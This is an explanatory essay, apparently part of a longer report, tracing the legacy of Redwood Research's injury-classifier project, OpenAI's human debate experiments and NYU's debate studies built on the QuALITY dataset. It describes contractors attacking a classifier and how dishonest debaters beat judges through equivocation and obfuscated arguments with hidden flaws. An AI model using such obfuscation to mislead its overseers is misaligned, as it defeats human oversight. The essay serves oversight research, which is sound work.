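Shlegeris and Thomas, who led Redwood, are two of the paper's twelve authors. The other ten, in alphabetical order, are Tim Bauman, Lawrence Chan, Daniel de Haas, Tao Lin, Noa Nabeshima, Seraphina Nix, Adam Scherlis, Peter Schmidt-Nielsen, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Daniel Ziegler. The project also involved people who are not listed as authors. Ziegler and colleagues thank Shauna Kravec, Dane Sherburn and Everett Smith for contributing to parts of it, and thank as a group the contractors, who spent many months labelling data and attacking the classifier.

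Some of the authors already had a lot of relevant skill. Ziegler had come from OpenAI's alignment team and was first author of a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, which the injury paper cites. He already knew how to turn human judgments into training data for a language model, which was much of what the injury project involved. If he later did good work of this kind, the project would deserve little credit for it. Chan was listed under UC Berkeley, with a note that he had done the work at Redwood, so he also had a research post outside the project.

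The two leaders had less of this background. Shlegeris had been a software engineer and then a researcher at MIRI, another alignment organisation, whose work had little to do with training neural networks. Thomas had a doctorate in physics and some machine learning papers. The 2023 critics considered this a serious weakness. They wrote that Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had about as much experience as a new PhD graduate, and that the lab would have made fewer avoidable mistakes with senior staff.

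In his answer, Steinhardt rated Shlegeris above most people with machine learning PhDs overall, strong on concepts but weaker at experiments, though much better at them than a year earlier. Some of the critics changed their view of Shlegeris as a result. Outsiders' observations of a skill improving are rare in these records, and this one is decent evidence that working at Redwood taught Shlegeris something. It is much weaker evidence about the injury classifier, because by then he had moved on to interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network.

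According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, everyone working on adversarial training left Redwood, basically because the work wasn't going very well. At its smallest, Redwood was little more than the two of them. Shlegeris was then the only one of the twelve authors still there, and the other eleven had taken whatever they learned elsewhere.

This isn't necessarily a loss. Redwood had said in October 2021 that preparing people for jobs at other organisations was part of its purpose. Whether it succeeded depends on what those eleven people did next. The podcast's account of Redwood's changing size gives the next employer of only one departing researcher, who went to Anthropic and was not an author of the classifier paper. Staff pages and later bylines could show where the others went. A later alignment paper by someone who had never done such research before 2021 would be much better evidence that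 the project built capacity than another one by Ziegler.

### Redwood's staff, from six to twenty to two

The project began with almost everyone at Redwood working on it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give these approximate numbers for the organisation:

| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 |
| January 2022 | About twice as many |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, including interns |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time |
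| Some time later | 2 |
| Recording of the podcast, 2025 | 12 full-time |

The figures are recollections, but the 2023 critics, who had shown Redwood a draft, gave a similar peak of 15 researchers, or 20 with interns. They also counted around ten departures by early 2023.

Redwood grew deliberately, planning to double its technical staff every six months. In late 2021 its leaders thought the injury project had gone pretty well, and they decided to continue with adversarial training and start a second line of research, on interpretability. Shlegeris now calls that assessment of the project "perhaps a little premature". At least some of the people who joined in 2022 therefore did so before Redwood recognised that the project had failed, so their arrival can't count as a benefit of the failure.

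Staff numbers later fell for several reasons. Many of the staff had always been temporary. Others left when Redwood lost faith in interpretability, and Shlegeris describes many of those departures as partly the employee's choice and partly his. In 2023, he and Greenblatt were also considering closing Redwood and joining AI companies, so they could not honestly tell employees who asked that their jobs were secure.

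The critics gave a harsher account of the departures, based on confidential conversations. They reported burnout and dismissals with little warning, and they thought the leadership did not treat work culture as a priority, which Redwood disputed. Outsiders can't check the individual cases, but a forward trace should still include staff who burn out, because a project that drives people out of the field reduces the field's capacity.

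### The paper that made Redwood's name

Redwood became well known for a different paper, published in late 2023. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that they and one colleague did the work on it. Of the three, only Shlegeris was also an author of the classifier paper. This small overlap suggests that the injury project did not produce the team behind the later paper.

Greenblatt is one of 16 people thanked in the earlier paper for reading drafts and giving feedback, which is a documented but weak connection. He had come to Redwood through the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a three-week course that Redwood ran in December 2021 for about 40 people who wanted to do AI safety research. He helped write the curriculum and worked as a teaching assistant, then stayed at Redwood.

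Redwood could have run that course with a different first research project, since Shlegeris got the idea for it from a programming bootcamp he attended at 19. If the course brought in the person who later did much of Redwood's best-known work, the credit belongs to Redwood, not the injury classifier. The course also deserves only partial credit for its participants' later careers. Shlegeris thinks many of them, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, but says a lot of them would have done so anyway.

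Greenblatt's first research at Redwood also links him directly to the project. It was on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker need only show that the model would fail on some kind of input, even if nobody can construct an example. Ziegler and colleagues had listed this as a direction for future work. By Greenblatt's own account, his research involved no machine learning models for a while and didn't succeed.

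### Whether the lessons carried over

A defender of the project could still say that Shlegeris learned how to run research and used what he learned in 2023. In the podcast, he does describe lessons from the project. He says Redwood should have assumed that its first machine learning paper would be bad and picked a project short enough that this wouldn't matter, perhaps a month long with something to show at the end. He also says it should have published sooner, set a lower bar for success, and looked for small contributions that nobody had yet bothered to make.

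Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe Redwood's 2022 interpretability work much as they describe the classifier project. They say Redwood focused too much on finding one method that would explain everything, spent too long on infrastructure, and ran too few simple experiments. The work included causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of what a network is doing, which helped make Redwood more pessimistic about interpretability. So by then Redwood either hadn't learned from the injury project to start small, or had learned it and not acted on it.

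The late-2023 paper looks more like a lesson applied, since two or three people finished it in about four months, but its follow-up took 16 or 17. Shlegeris attributes the delay to divided attention, inexperienced researchers and his not sorting out the experimental setup early enough. He thinks they were lucky, with the first paper, to find a setup that was easy to study. A team that had learned to do research quickly would not usually take four times as long on its next paper. The injury project may still have helped, perhaps by making its leaders quicker to abandon things that weren't working, but nothing in this history shows that the later success depended on it.

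The team's honesty about its results is a better candidate. In his September post, Ziegler wrote that the original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Shlegeris recalls that Redwood felt pressure to look strong and competent while competing with Anthropic for staff. In a later review under dmz's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, praised the correction and said that Redwood seemed to have changed its behaviour deeply and had not made similar errors since. Ziegler had thanked Habryka for feedback on the post, so Habryka wasn't a disinterested reader, and his judgment covers only the period up to his review. Even so, he names a specific change in behaviour that followed a specific mistake, and most claims about lessons learned are less specific. His claim could be tested by comparing what Redwood said about its later papers with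 what other researchers found.

### The code, the tool and later filters

According to the final version's checklist, the appendix links to the code and data. Ziegler and colleagues also gave a web address where anyone could try the rewriting tool. A researcher tracing the project can therefore search for the snippets, the training code and the interface.

Only part of the interface was new. The paper credits the highlighting of important words to earlier work by Eric Wallace and colleagues, so a later tool with highlights could have taken the idea from them. Redwood added the ranked list of replacement words, so that list is the better feature to look for in other people's code. Its makers don't expect a search to find much. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think people who build filters today mostly have language models generate the attacks, and that the tools they give human attackers are, if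 anything, less sophisticated than Redwood's.

The best test is a later success at nearly the same task. In 2025, Anthropic published its first work on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers even when users try to trick it. Someone tracing backward from these filters could easily take Redwood's project for an ancestor, because both projects trained a classifier to block unwanted output and had people attack it. Redwood had done so in 2021, before chatbots were common.

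Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether the Redwood paper had helped. He recalls Perez saying that it was not influential, or not very influential, and seems unsure which. Although second-hand, this is strong evidence, because Shlegeris had good reason to remember a more flattering reply. Perez also knew about the project, since he is thanked in the paper for reading drafts. A citation in an Anthropic paper would count against his answer only if the surrounding sentence showed that the paper used something from Redwood's work.

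Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic got good results with simpler methods and never needed more elaborate ones. Shlegeris points to differences between the projects. Redwood used what he calls a "dumb and fake definition of failure" and did not think of language models as systems that answer questions. Greenblatt also says that Redwood should have written something like the Constitutional Classifiers paper in 2022 or 2023. By then it had the experience and the tools, but it did not take the step that would have made them useful. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the project helped make the later work possible.

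The two of them think of one way the project might have helped without leaving a trace in any paper. Redwood hired many of its contractors through a company called Surge, and if Anthropic used the same company, some of the people attacking Anthropic's filters may have learned the job at Redwood. Greenblatt offers this mostly as a joke, and neither knows whether it happened. But months of practice at fooling a classifier builds skill, and people who were not authors did most of that practice.

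### Who links to the project

Much of the discussion of this project took place on forums, so paper citations give only part of the picture. LessWrong lists 11 pages that mention dmz's takeaways post. The first five on the list make a small sample, biased towards popular posts:

| Page that mentions the post | What the link can show |
|---|---|
| Redwood's original report on the project | Correction: the team added a notice saying that the report was too positive |
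| Results of LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2022 | Recognition, but no use |
| An essay arguing against most reasons for doing interpretability research | Needs reading |
| A funder's list of research directions in AI safety | Needs reading |
| An essay on AI safety when machine learning systems are easy to attack | Needs reading |

Two of the five are not evidence that another team used the work. The funder's list is the most interesting of the other three. If it cites the post as a reason to support better-designed work of the same kind, the failure influenced where money went. But that would be a benefit of publishing an honest account of the mistakes, and it would not show that anyone at Redwood had become a better researcher.

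Attention to the project is also easy to mistake for use of its work. *Astral Codex Ten*, a widely read blog, devoted a post to the project, and Shlegeris recommends that post to people who want to know more. Probably far more people know about the injury classifier than have used anything from it. Shlegeris himself says the paper has been "quite unimpactful".

### What the money might have bought instead

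The 2023 critics also asked what else the money could have paid for. They counted just over $21 million in funding for Redwood and at first judged its research against the whole amount. Thomas pointed out that about a third had gone towards Constellation, an office Redwood ran and shared with other organisations, and the critics revised their figure to $14 million. That sum covered all of Redwood's research and operations, so the injury project cost at most $14 million and probably far less.

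The critics compared Redwood with an academic alignment centre at Berkeley that received about $3 million a year, and argued that Redwood had not produced enough to justify the difference in funding. They later estimated that Redwood could have done research of the same quality and quantity for $4 million to $8 million over two years. These are rough judgments by anonymous critics. Steinhardt objected that their way of judging output would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially in its early years.

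Thomas's main reply was that most of the value Redwood expected to produce depended on getting more research out of each dollar than it had so far. This is an unusually good capacity-building claim because he made it before the outcome was known. The paper that made Redwood well known appeared later the same year, from a staff of four, as he would have hoped. But by then Redwood had given up both of the research programmes on which it had spent most of its money, and had parted with most of the people it had hired for them. Greenblatt says that he, Shlegeris and Thomas had come to think that having so many staff was a mistake. Redwood may have improved as much by dropping those programmes and staff as through any capacity it had built.

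## OpenAI's debate experiments with human judges, 2018–2020

Redwood's team could not tell whether its method had failed or whether it had applied the method badly. An earlier OpenAI project also missed its goal, but its researchers described specifically what had gone wrong, and theorists have since tried to work around that problem. This makes the project's influence easier to trace, although much of it came from a negative result rather than from skills or tools.

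### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns by trying to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports or compare every destination, because each debater had a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other's case. A debate follows a single line of argument,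 so it can be short even when the full case would be enormous.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting. They also offered a theorem that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that perfect debaters have unlimited computing power, which caused problems later. In the paper's one experiment, a simple classifier that saw six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

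### Testing the idea on people

Language models in 2018 were far from able to debate like this, so OpenAI tested the idea on people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the work done in the second half of 2019, mainly by Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. People who understood a question well stood in for powerful AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong answer by whatever means worked, and a judge who knew less had to pick the right answer.

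The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

The team first planned to show transcripts to online crowd workers and test whether debate improved their accuracy over a baseline. The workers tended to rush, but even smart, motivated people who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team then set a stricter target, requiring judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They reasoned that if honesty had a real advantage, it should be obvious without statistics.

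In February 2020, before they knew the outcome, Barnes and colleagues also published what would count as success or failure. Success would be a set of rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious debaters. A negative result would ideally be "a crisp problem that demonstrates why debate is impossible", at least for some kinds of question.

The researchers ran debates, found out how the dishonest side was winning, and changed the rules. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made each round take up one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge ruled only on the last and narrowest claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a version of the ice puzzle about an iceberg, one debater argued that "the iceberg" displaced more water as its air escaped. The debater could mean the ice and air together when defending one step, and the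 ice alone when defending another.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit them. An AI system is easy to copy, but human debaters had to agree to go back and replay the debate, or bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. In theory, cross-examination also extended what perfect debaters could prove to a judge from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems thought to be larger.

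### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as of December 2020 the team had not been able to fix it.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 89 × 97. The honest debater hasn't found those factors but has run a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding any. The dishonest debater insists that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 92.9, so the dishonest debater makes two claims:

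1. No number from 2 to 46 divides 8,633.
2. No number from 47 to 92 divides 8,633.

If both were true, 8,633 would be prime. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which, and can dispute only one. If the debater chooses the first, every step the judge checks will be correct, and the dishonest side wins. If the debater chooses the second, the opponent splits it into 47–69 and 70–92, and the debater has to guess again. Reaching 89 takes six or seven correct guesses in a row, and the chance of that is roughly one in a hundred.

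With so small a number, the honest debater could try all 91 candidates. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with far too many candidates to try. The judge cannot easily settle the matter by reading the honest argument either, because it may also be long and the dishonest debater can claim that it too contains an error.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would be a serious problem, because a judge might see that finding factors is much harder than checking a test for primes. They were more worried about physics. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues that it is true and that it supports the answer, and then defends both points the same way. In a version that uses only formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them is always false. Honest arguments about the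 same puzzles were no easier to check. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side.

As far as the researchers could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. This is a strong claim, but about a small set of puzzles. When a commenter asked whether they had asked other experts to look for flaws in the arguments, the reply was "Not systematically", so a more skilled opponent might have found some of the flaws.

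The general worry was also older than the experiments. Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised it several years before, for cases where playing perfectly would take too much computing. The new observation, in their view, was that people could often create the same situation in ordinary-language debates, in ways that seemed hard to tell from honest play. They concluded that judges could still trust arguments small enough that a search would find a single flaw, and arguments robust enough to fail only if they had many flaws.

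### What later theory took from the experiments

Two theoretical papers have since made progress on roughly those two kinds of argument, and Irving is an author of both. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) deal with arguments short enough to write out in full. In the simplest version using cross-examination, one debater writes down every step, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with about as much work as solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is.

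The theorems need strong assumptions. The debaters must be able to produce an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish, and they must predict human judgments accurately. Where those judgments vary from person to person, small shifts in them must not add up to a different answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stated target was the 2018 proposal's assumption that the honest side could carry out impossibly long computations, not the problem that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. They bring up the 2020 result among their open problems, warning that giving both debaters unlimited power "runs into what is referred to by Barnes and Christiano" as the obfuscated argument problem. They avoid it by requiring the whole argument in writing, so that the honest side can check every step.

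They did use cross-examination, however, and credit it to the OpenAI team. In the simplest setting, without cross-examination, the judge's time grows with the memory the computation needs, whereas with it the time depends mainly on the length of a single question put to a human. Their theorem therefore relies on a rule that the OpenAI team introduced to stop people equivocating about icebergs, which is clear evidence that the team's work was used.

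The requirement to write everything out is a serious limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from June 2024, explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while a version that people can check is far too long to produce. Exploring only part of the longer version is the natural workaround, but it brings back obfuscated arguments.

In this case, later theorists did target the 2020 problem, obfuscation. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call obfuscation "not merely a theoretical concern" because "it emerged naturally in prior empirical work", and they cite the December 2020 post for this. That is the clearest statement in these papers of what the human experiments contributed.

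Their protocol no longer requires anyone to find the flaw:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks one of these for the next round and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate.

The prover gains only by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and gains more when the error is larger. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a huge number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator knows that there is a factor but not where, so gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover doesn't know where it is either, so will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If that range is split into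 ten again, the estimate for each part is off by only one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument that neither side can check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep that prover's average reward low, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts. An honest prover can win only if it can also answer every smaller question and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts only slightly affect the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, flaws in a tenth of all the studies would not overturn the majority. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one bad step can ruin them, so the judge may reject sound proofs along with unsound ones. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the verdict in any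 one debate may still be wrong.

The main theorem in the original preprint had an error caused by how the paper defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error and credits the fix to three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun. Neither OpenAI write-up credits any of them, so at least some of the skill that made this theorem work came from elsewhere.

Barnes is thanked in the paper for probing the stability requirement, and she responded publicly when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced it on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The theorem addresses that problem, but nobody has yet shown that real arguments are usually stable enough for the solution to work in practice.

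The work has continued in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and four colleagues, cites the first OpenAI write-up. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites both theoretical papers, which connects it indirectly to the experiments. Citations alone don't establish that either paper used anything from the human debates.

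About 60 posts and comments link to *Debate update*, compared with 11 for Redwood's takeaways post. They include the 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five pages describing research areas for its Alignment Project, so people who set research priorities clearly know about the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, cites both OpenAI write-ups and thanks Barnes for comments. Later reading comprehension experiments, such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), also cite both write-ups.

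The evidence shows that later work used ideas from these experiments, which is the second of the four steps, and partly supports the third, dependence. The evidence for dependence is strongest for cross-examination, because the 2023 theorems that rely on it would need a substitute. It is weaker for the obstacle itself, because Irving had raised the general problem before the experiments and the proofs don't use any data from them. The human debates gave theorists a reason to take the problem seriously, and perhaps to work on it sooner, but nothing shows how much later the papers would have come without them. The evidence doesn't establish the fourth step, a gain over what the same people would otherwise have done.

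### Where the people went

Irving is the obvious person to follow because he co-wrote the 2018 proposal, worked on the experiments and is an author of both theoretical papers. Bylines list him at Google DeepMind in November 2023. He did his part of the prover-estimator work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the July 2026 version lists him at an organisation called Resolution. His career shows that work on the problem continued, but it's poor evidence that the experiments gave him the ability to do it, because he had already proved the first theorem about debate in 2018.

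A forward trace also has to include the others. Ouyang became first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions using human feedback, with Christiano among his coauthors. Christiano had already published on learning from human preferences in 2017, before the debate proposal, but anyone tracing backward from the 2022 paper could see that both men had worked on the debate project and give it some of the credit.

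William Saunders, who built the web interface for the later debates, is a more promising lead. In 2022 he was first author of a paper on models that critique text to help human evaluators, and Ouyang was a coauthor. The 2018 proposal had also described training a system to point out flaws in answers, so the work overlaps in both people and subject, but this establishes only a connection.

Barnes and Christiano thank Adam Scherlis, a contractor who took part in the experiments, and an Adam Scherlis also co-wrote Redwood's injury classifier paper with eleven others. If they are the same person, at least one member of Redwood's team had already practised arguing in front of human judges, which would complicate any claim that he learned about such experiments at Redwood.

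The clearest evidence that know-how passed to someone else is in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes recommended that future experiments use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and that researchers ask whether judges get the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Her team had adopted the same standard in 2019, after its first plan failed. Irving replied that he had urged this on Jacob Pfau a few weeks earlier, as a difference between her experiments and some later ones. Pfau co-wrote the safety case sketch and is not credited in either OpenAI write-up. If he then designed an experiment to that standard, it would be a documented case of a failed project's practical lesson reaching a new researcher. However, the advice is recorded only in a comment, and one would still need to show that he couldn't easily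 have worked it out himself.

Barnes had previously been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, and was still at OpenAI when she appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021). She later founded the evaluation group that became METR. Its evaluations test whether an AI system can complete a task on its own, whereas the debate experiments tested whether a judge could recognise a right answer.

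Some practical skills could have carried over. The debate team had to find questions with unambiguous answers and screen judges for attention and critical reasoning. It also used a "question-definer", who settled what a puzzle meant without seeing the debate. People who design tests for AI systems face similar difficulties, but so do many other experimenters, and Barnes could have learned to handle them elsewhere. Her comments about strict standards concern tests of debate, so they don't show that she applied the same lesson at METR. The only established link between the debate project and METR is therefore Barnes, who worked on the first and founded the second, unless she or an early colleague can identify something the evaluations took from it.

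## New York University's debate null results and the QuALITY dataset, 2021–2024

OpenAI's researchers had kept changing the rules of debate to see what would go wrong. A group at New York University (NYU) ran more conventional experiments, comparing how well people answered questions with and without arguments for both sides. The arguments made no detectable difference in either of the two such experiments it published in 2022.

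The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that several later debate studies also used, some with much better results. Anyone tracing backward from those studies will find both the failed experiments and the dataset, and will have to work out which one the later work drew on.

### Questions about long stories

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) describe *QuALITY*, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. About three-quarters of the texts are stories, mostly science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than most language models could then read at once. The team wanted to help people build and test models that understand long documents.

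Twenty-two freelance writers read the texts in full and wrote QuALITY's questions, each with four possible answers. One group of annotators answered with no time limit, and another had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most of the timed group got wrong went into the hard half of the dataset. In a separate check with no time limit, people got 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones right, while the best model scored 55.4% overall.

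The untimed annotators also marked the most tempting wrong answer to each question. Debate researchers later used these labels to turn four-option questions into debates between two answers.

### One round of arguments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people picked the right answer more often after reading one argument for it and one for a wrong answer. The longer-term aim was to train models to write such arguments. Fourteen freelance writers argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters and chose one to three short extracts from the story as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a bigger one if that answer was wrong.

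The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question, with access to the whole story. The team compared three conditions: the story alone, the story with the extracts, and the story with the extracts and arguments.

Judges were right least often with the story alone (62.5–70.2%), more often with extracts and arguments (67.7–71.7%), and most often with extracts but no arguments (72.3–74.0%). Accuracy varied a little within each condition, depending on which of three ways the team had used to pick the wrong answer.

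Judges did better with the extracts, which shows that the test could detect help and makes the null result more informative. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result either, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments, but judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

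Parrish and colleagues suggested that the format might explain the null result. Each writer had worked without seeing the other's argument, so neither pointed out weaknesses in it.

### A second round

The group tested this idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers added replies to the arguments from the first experiment. The team tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment, again with access to the story. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses at first made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. The team later raised that threshold to 75%.

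These are the results after both rounds. In the remaining cases the judges abstained.

| Incentive to abstain | Extracts only | Extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 74.8% right, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% right, 20.7% wrong |
| Stronger | 66.7% right, 13.7% wrong | 64.7% right, 13.3% wrong |

The arguments had no statistically significant effect, although an experiment with 16 judges could easily miss a small one.

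The team also checked the writers' work on a sample of four stories, rating the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average. In that sample, 90% of the replies supporting right answers and 85% of those supporting wrong ones clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. These checks let the researchers rule out some kinds of bad execution, whereas Redwood could not say whether its method or its execution had failed.

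They could not rule out that the judges had little use for arguments because the story was in front of them. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were also matters of interpretation, and a writer could reasonably defend either answer.

"Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions" warned that its results were not strong evidence against debate in general. "Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions" concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension. That conclusion turned out to be too broad.

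### Later debates hid the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and six colleagues at NYU used hard QuALITY questions but didn't let the judge see the story. The debaters had read it and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Most of the 19 debaters and judges came from the university's debating team.

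Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having been told to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, a significant difference. During a debate, judges saw only 3.5% of the average story. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence and at lying convincingly.

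In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models did help judges answer more accurately. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The judges, both people and models, again could not see the story.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question only |
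|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

These results don't contradict the earlier null results, because the two sets of experiments compared debate with different baselines. In the 2022 experiments, judges without arguments still had the story and the extracts, and were right about three-quarters of the time. In the later experiments, judges without help were close to guessing, so debate had much more room to improve accuracy.

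Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, provide the best evidence for this explanation. They ran debates between copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine tasks, with 128 questions each and models as judges. On three tasks, including QuALITY, they hid an article from the judge. Debate on these tasks beat both consultancy and having the judge answer without the article, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

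The number of rounds, which the NYU group had first suspected, seems to matter less. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. All three studies used model debaters, so extra rounds might still help when the debaters are human.

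Khan and colleagues found that model judges were much more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they also saw arguments, because the arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Human judges in the two NYU experiments from 2022 had also done slightly better without the arguments.

### Which project gets credit for the dataset

A failed project deserves credit for a dataset only if the dataset would not have existed, or would have appeared later, without the project. The first thing to check is when the dataset was made, which may be well before the year in a citation. The first version of QuALITY came out in December 2021, before the two debate papers that reported null results in April and October 2022. Khan and colleagues cite the dataset's 2022 conference version, which dates it to the same year as both null results.

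Even first-version dates can mislead, because work on a paper may start long before it appears. But for the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues took their stories and questions from a draft of QuALITY, so the questions existed before anyone wrote arguments about them.

The order alone doesn't prove that the projects were independent, since a lab might build a dataset for an experiment it plans to run later. Five of the single-turn paper's seven authors had worked on QuALITY, and the two papers list several of the same funders. But Pang and colleagues explain their choices in terms of testing models, and they set up a public leaderboard for models, which a debate experiment would not need. A grant application or planning document from 2021 that gave debate as a reason for building the dataset would change this conclusion.

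Other researchers have also used QuALITY for its original purpose. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long inputs, reuses 202 questions about 20 of the stories and corrects some errors. This reuse required nothing from the debate experiments.

The later debate studies used QuALITY, but it is less clear how much they depended on it. Including the cost of discarded questions, each question in the dataset cost $9.10 to collect, or about $61,000 in total. Khan and colleagues used fewer than 900 questions, which would have cost about $8,000 at that rate. Collecting suitable ones from scratch would have cost more, because they used only hard questions on which all the unhurried annotators had agreed. So QuALITY saved them money and probably months of work. The results don't seem to depend on QuALITY, since Kenton and colleagues got similar ones from two other datasets with hidden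 articles. They included QuALITY partly to allow "comparison to existing work", so its earlier use in debate research was one reason they chose it.

Listing each item separately shows how little of the reuse goes back to the null experiments:

| Item | Date created | Created by which project | Reused by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY questions | First released December 2021; draft in use earlier | NYU benchmark for long texts | Both NYU null experiments, Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, *L-Eval* |
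| 2,944 arguments with extracts | Released April 2022 | Single-turn null experiment | Two-turn null experiment |
| Replies to those arguments | Published October 2022 | Two-turn null experiment | None of the later studies in this table |
| Debates with a hidden story, and consultancy | 2023 | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues |
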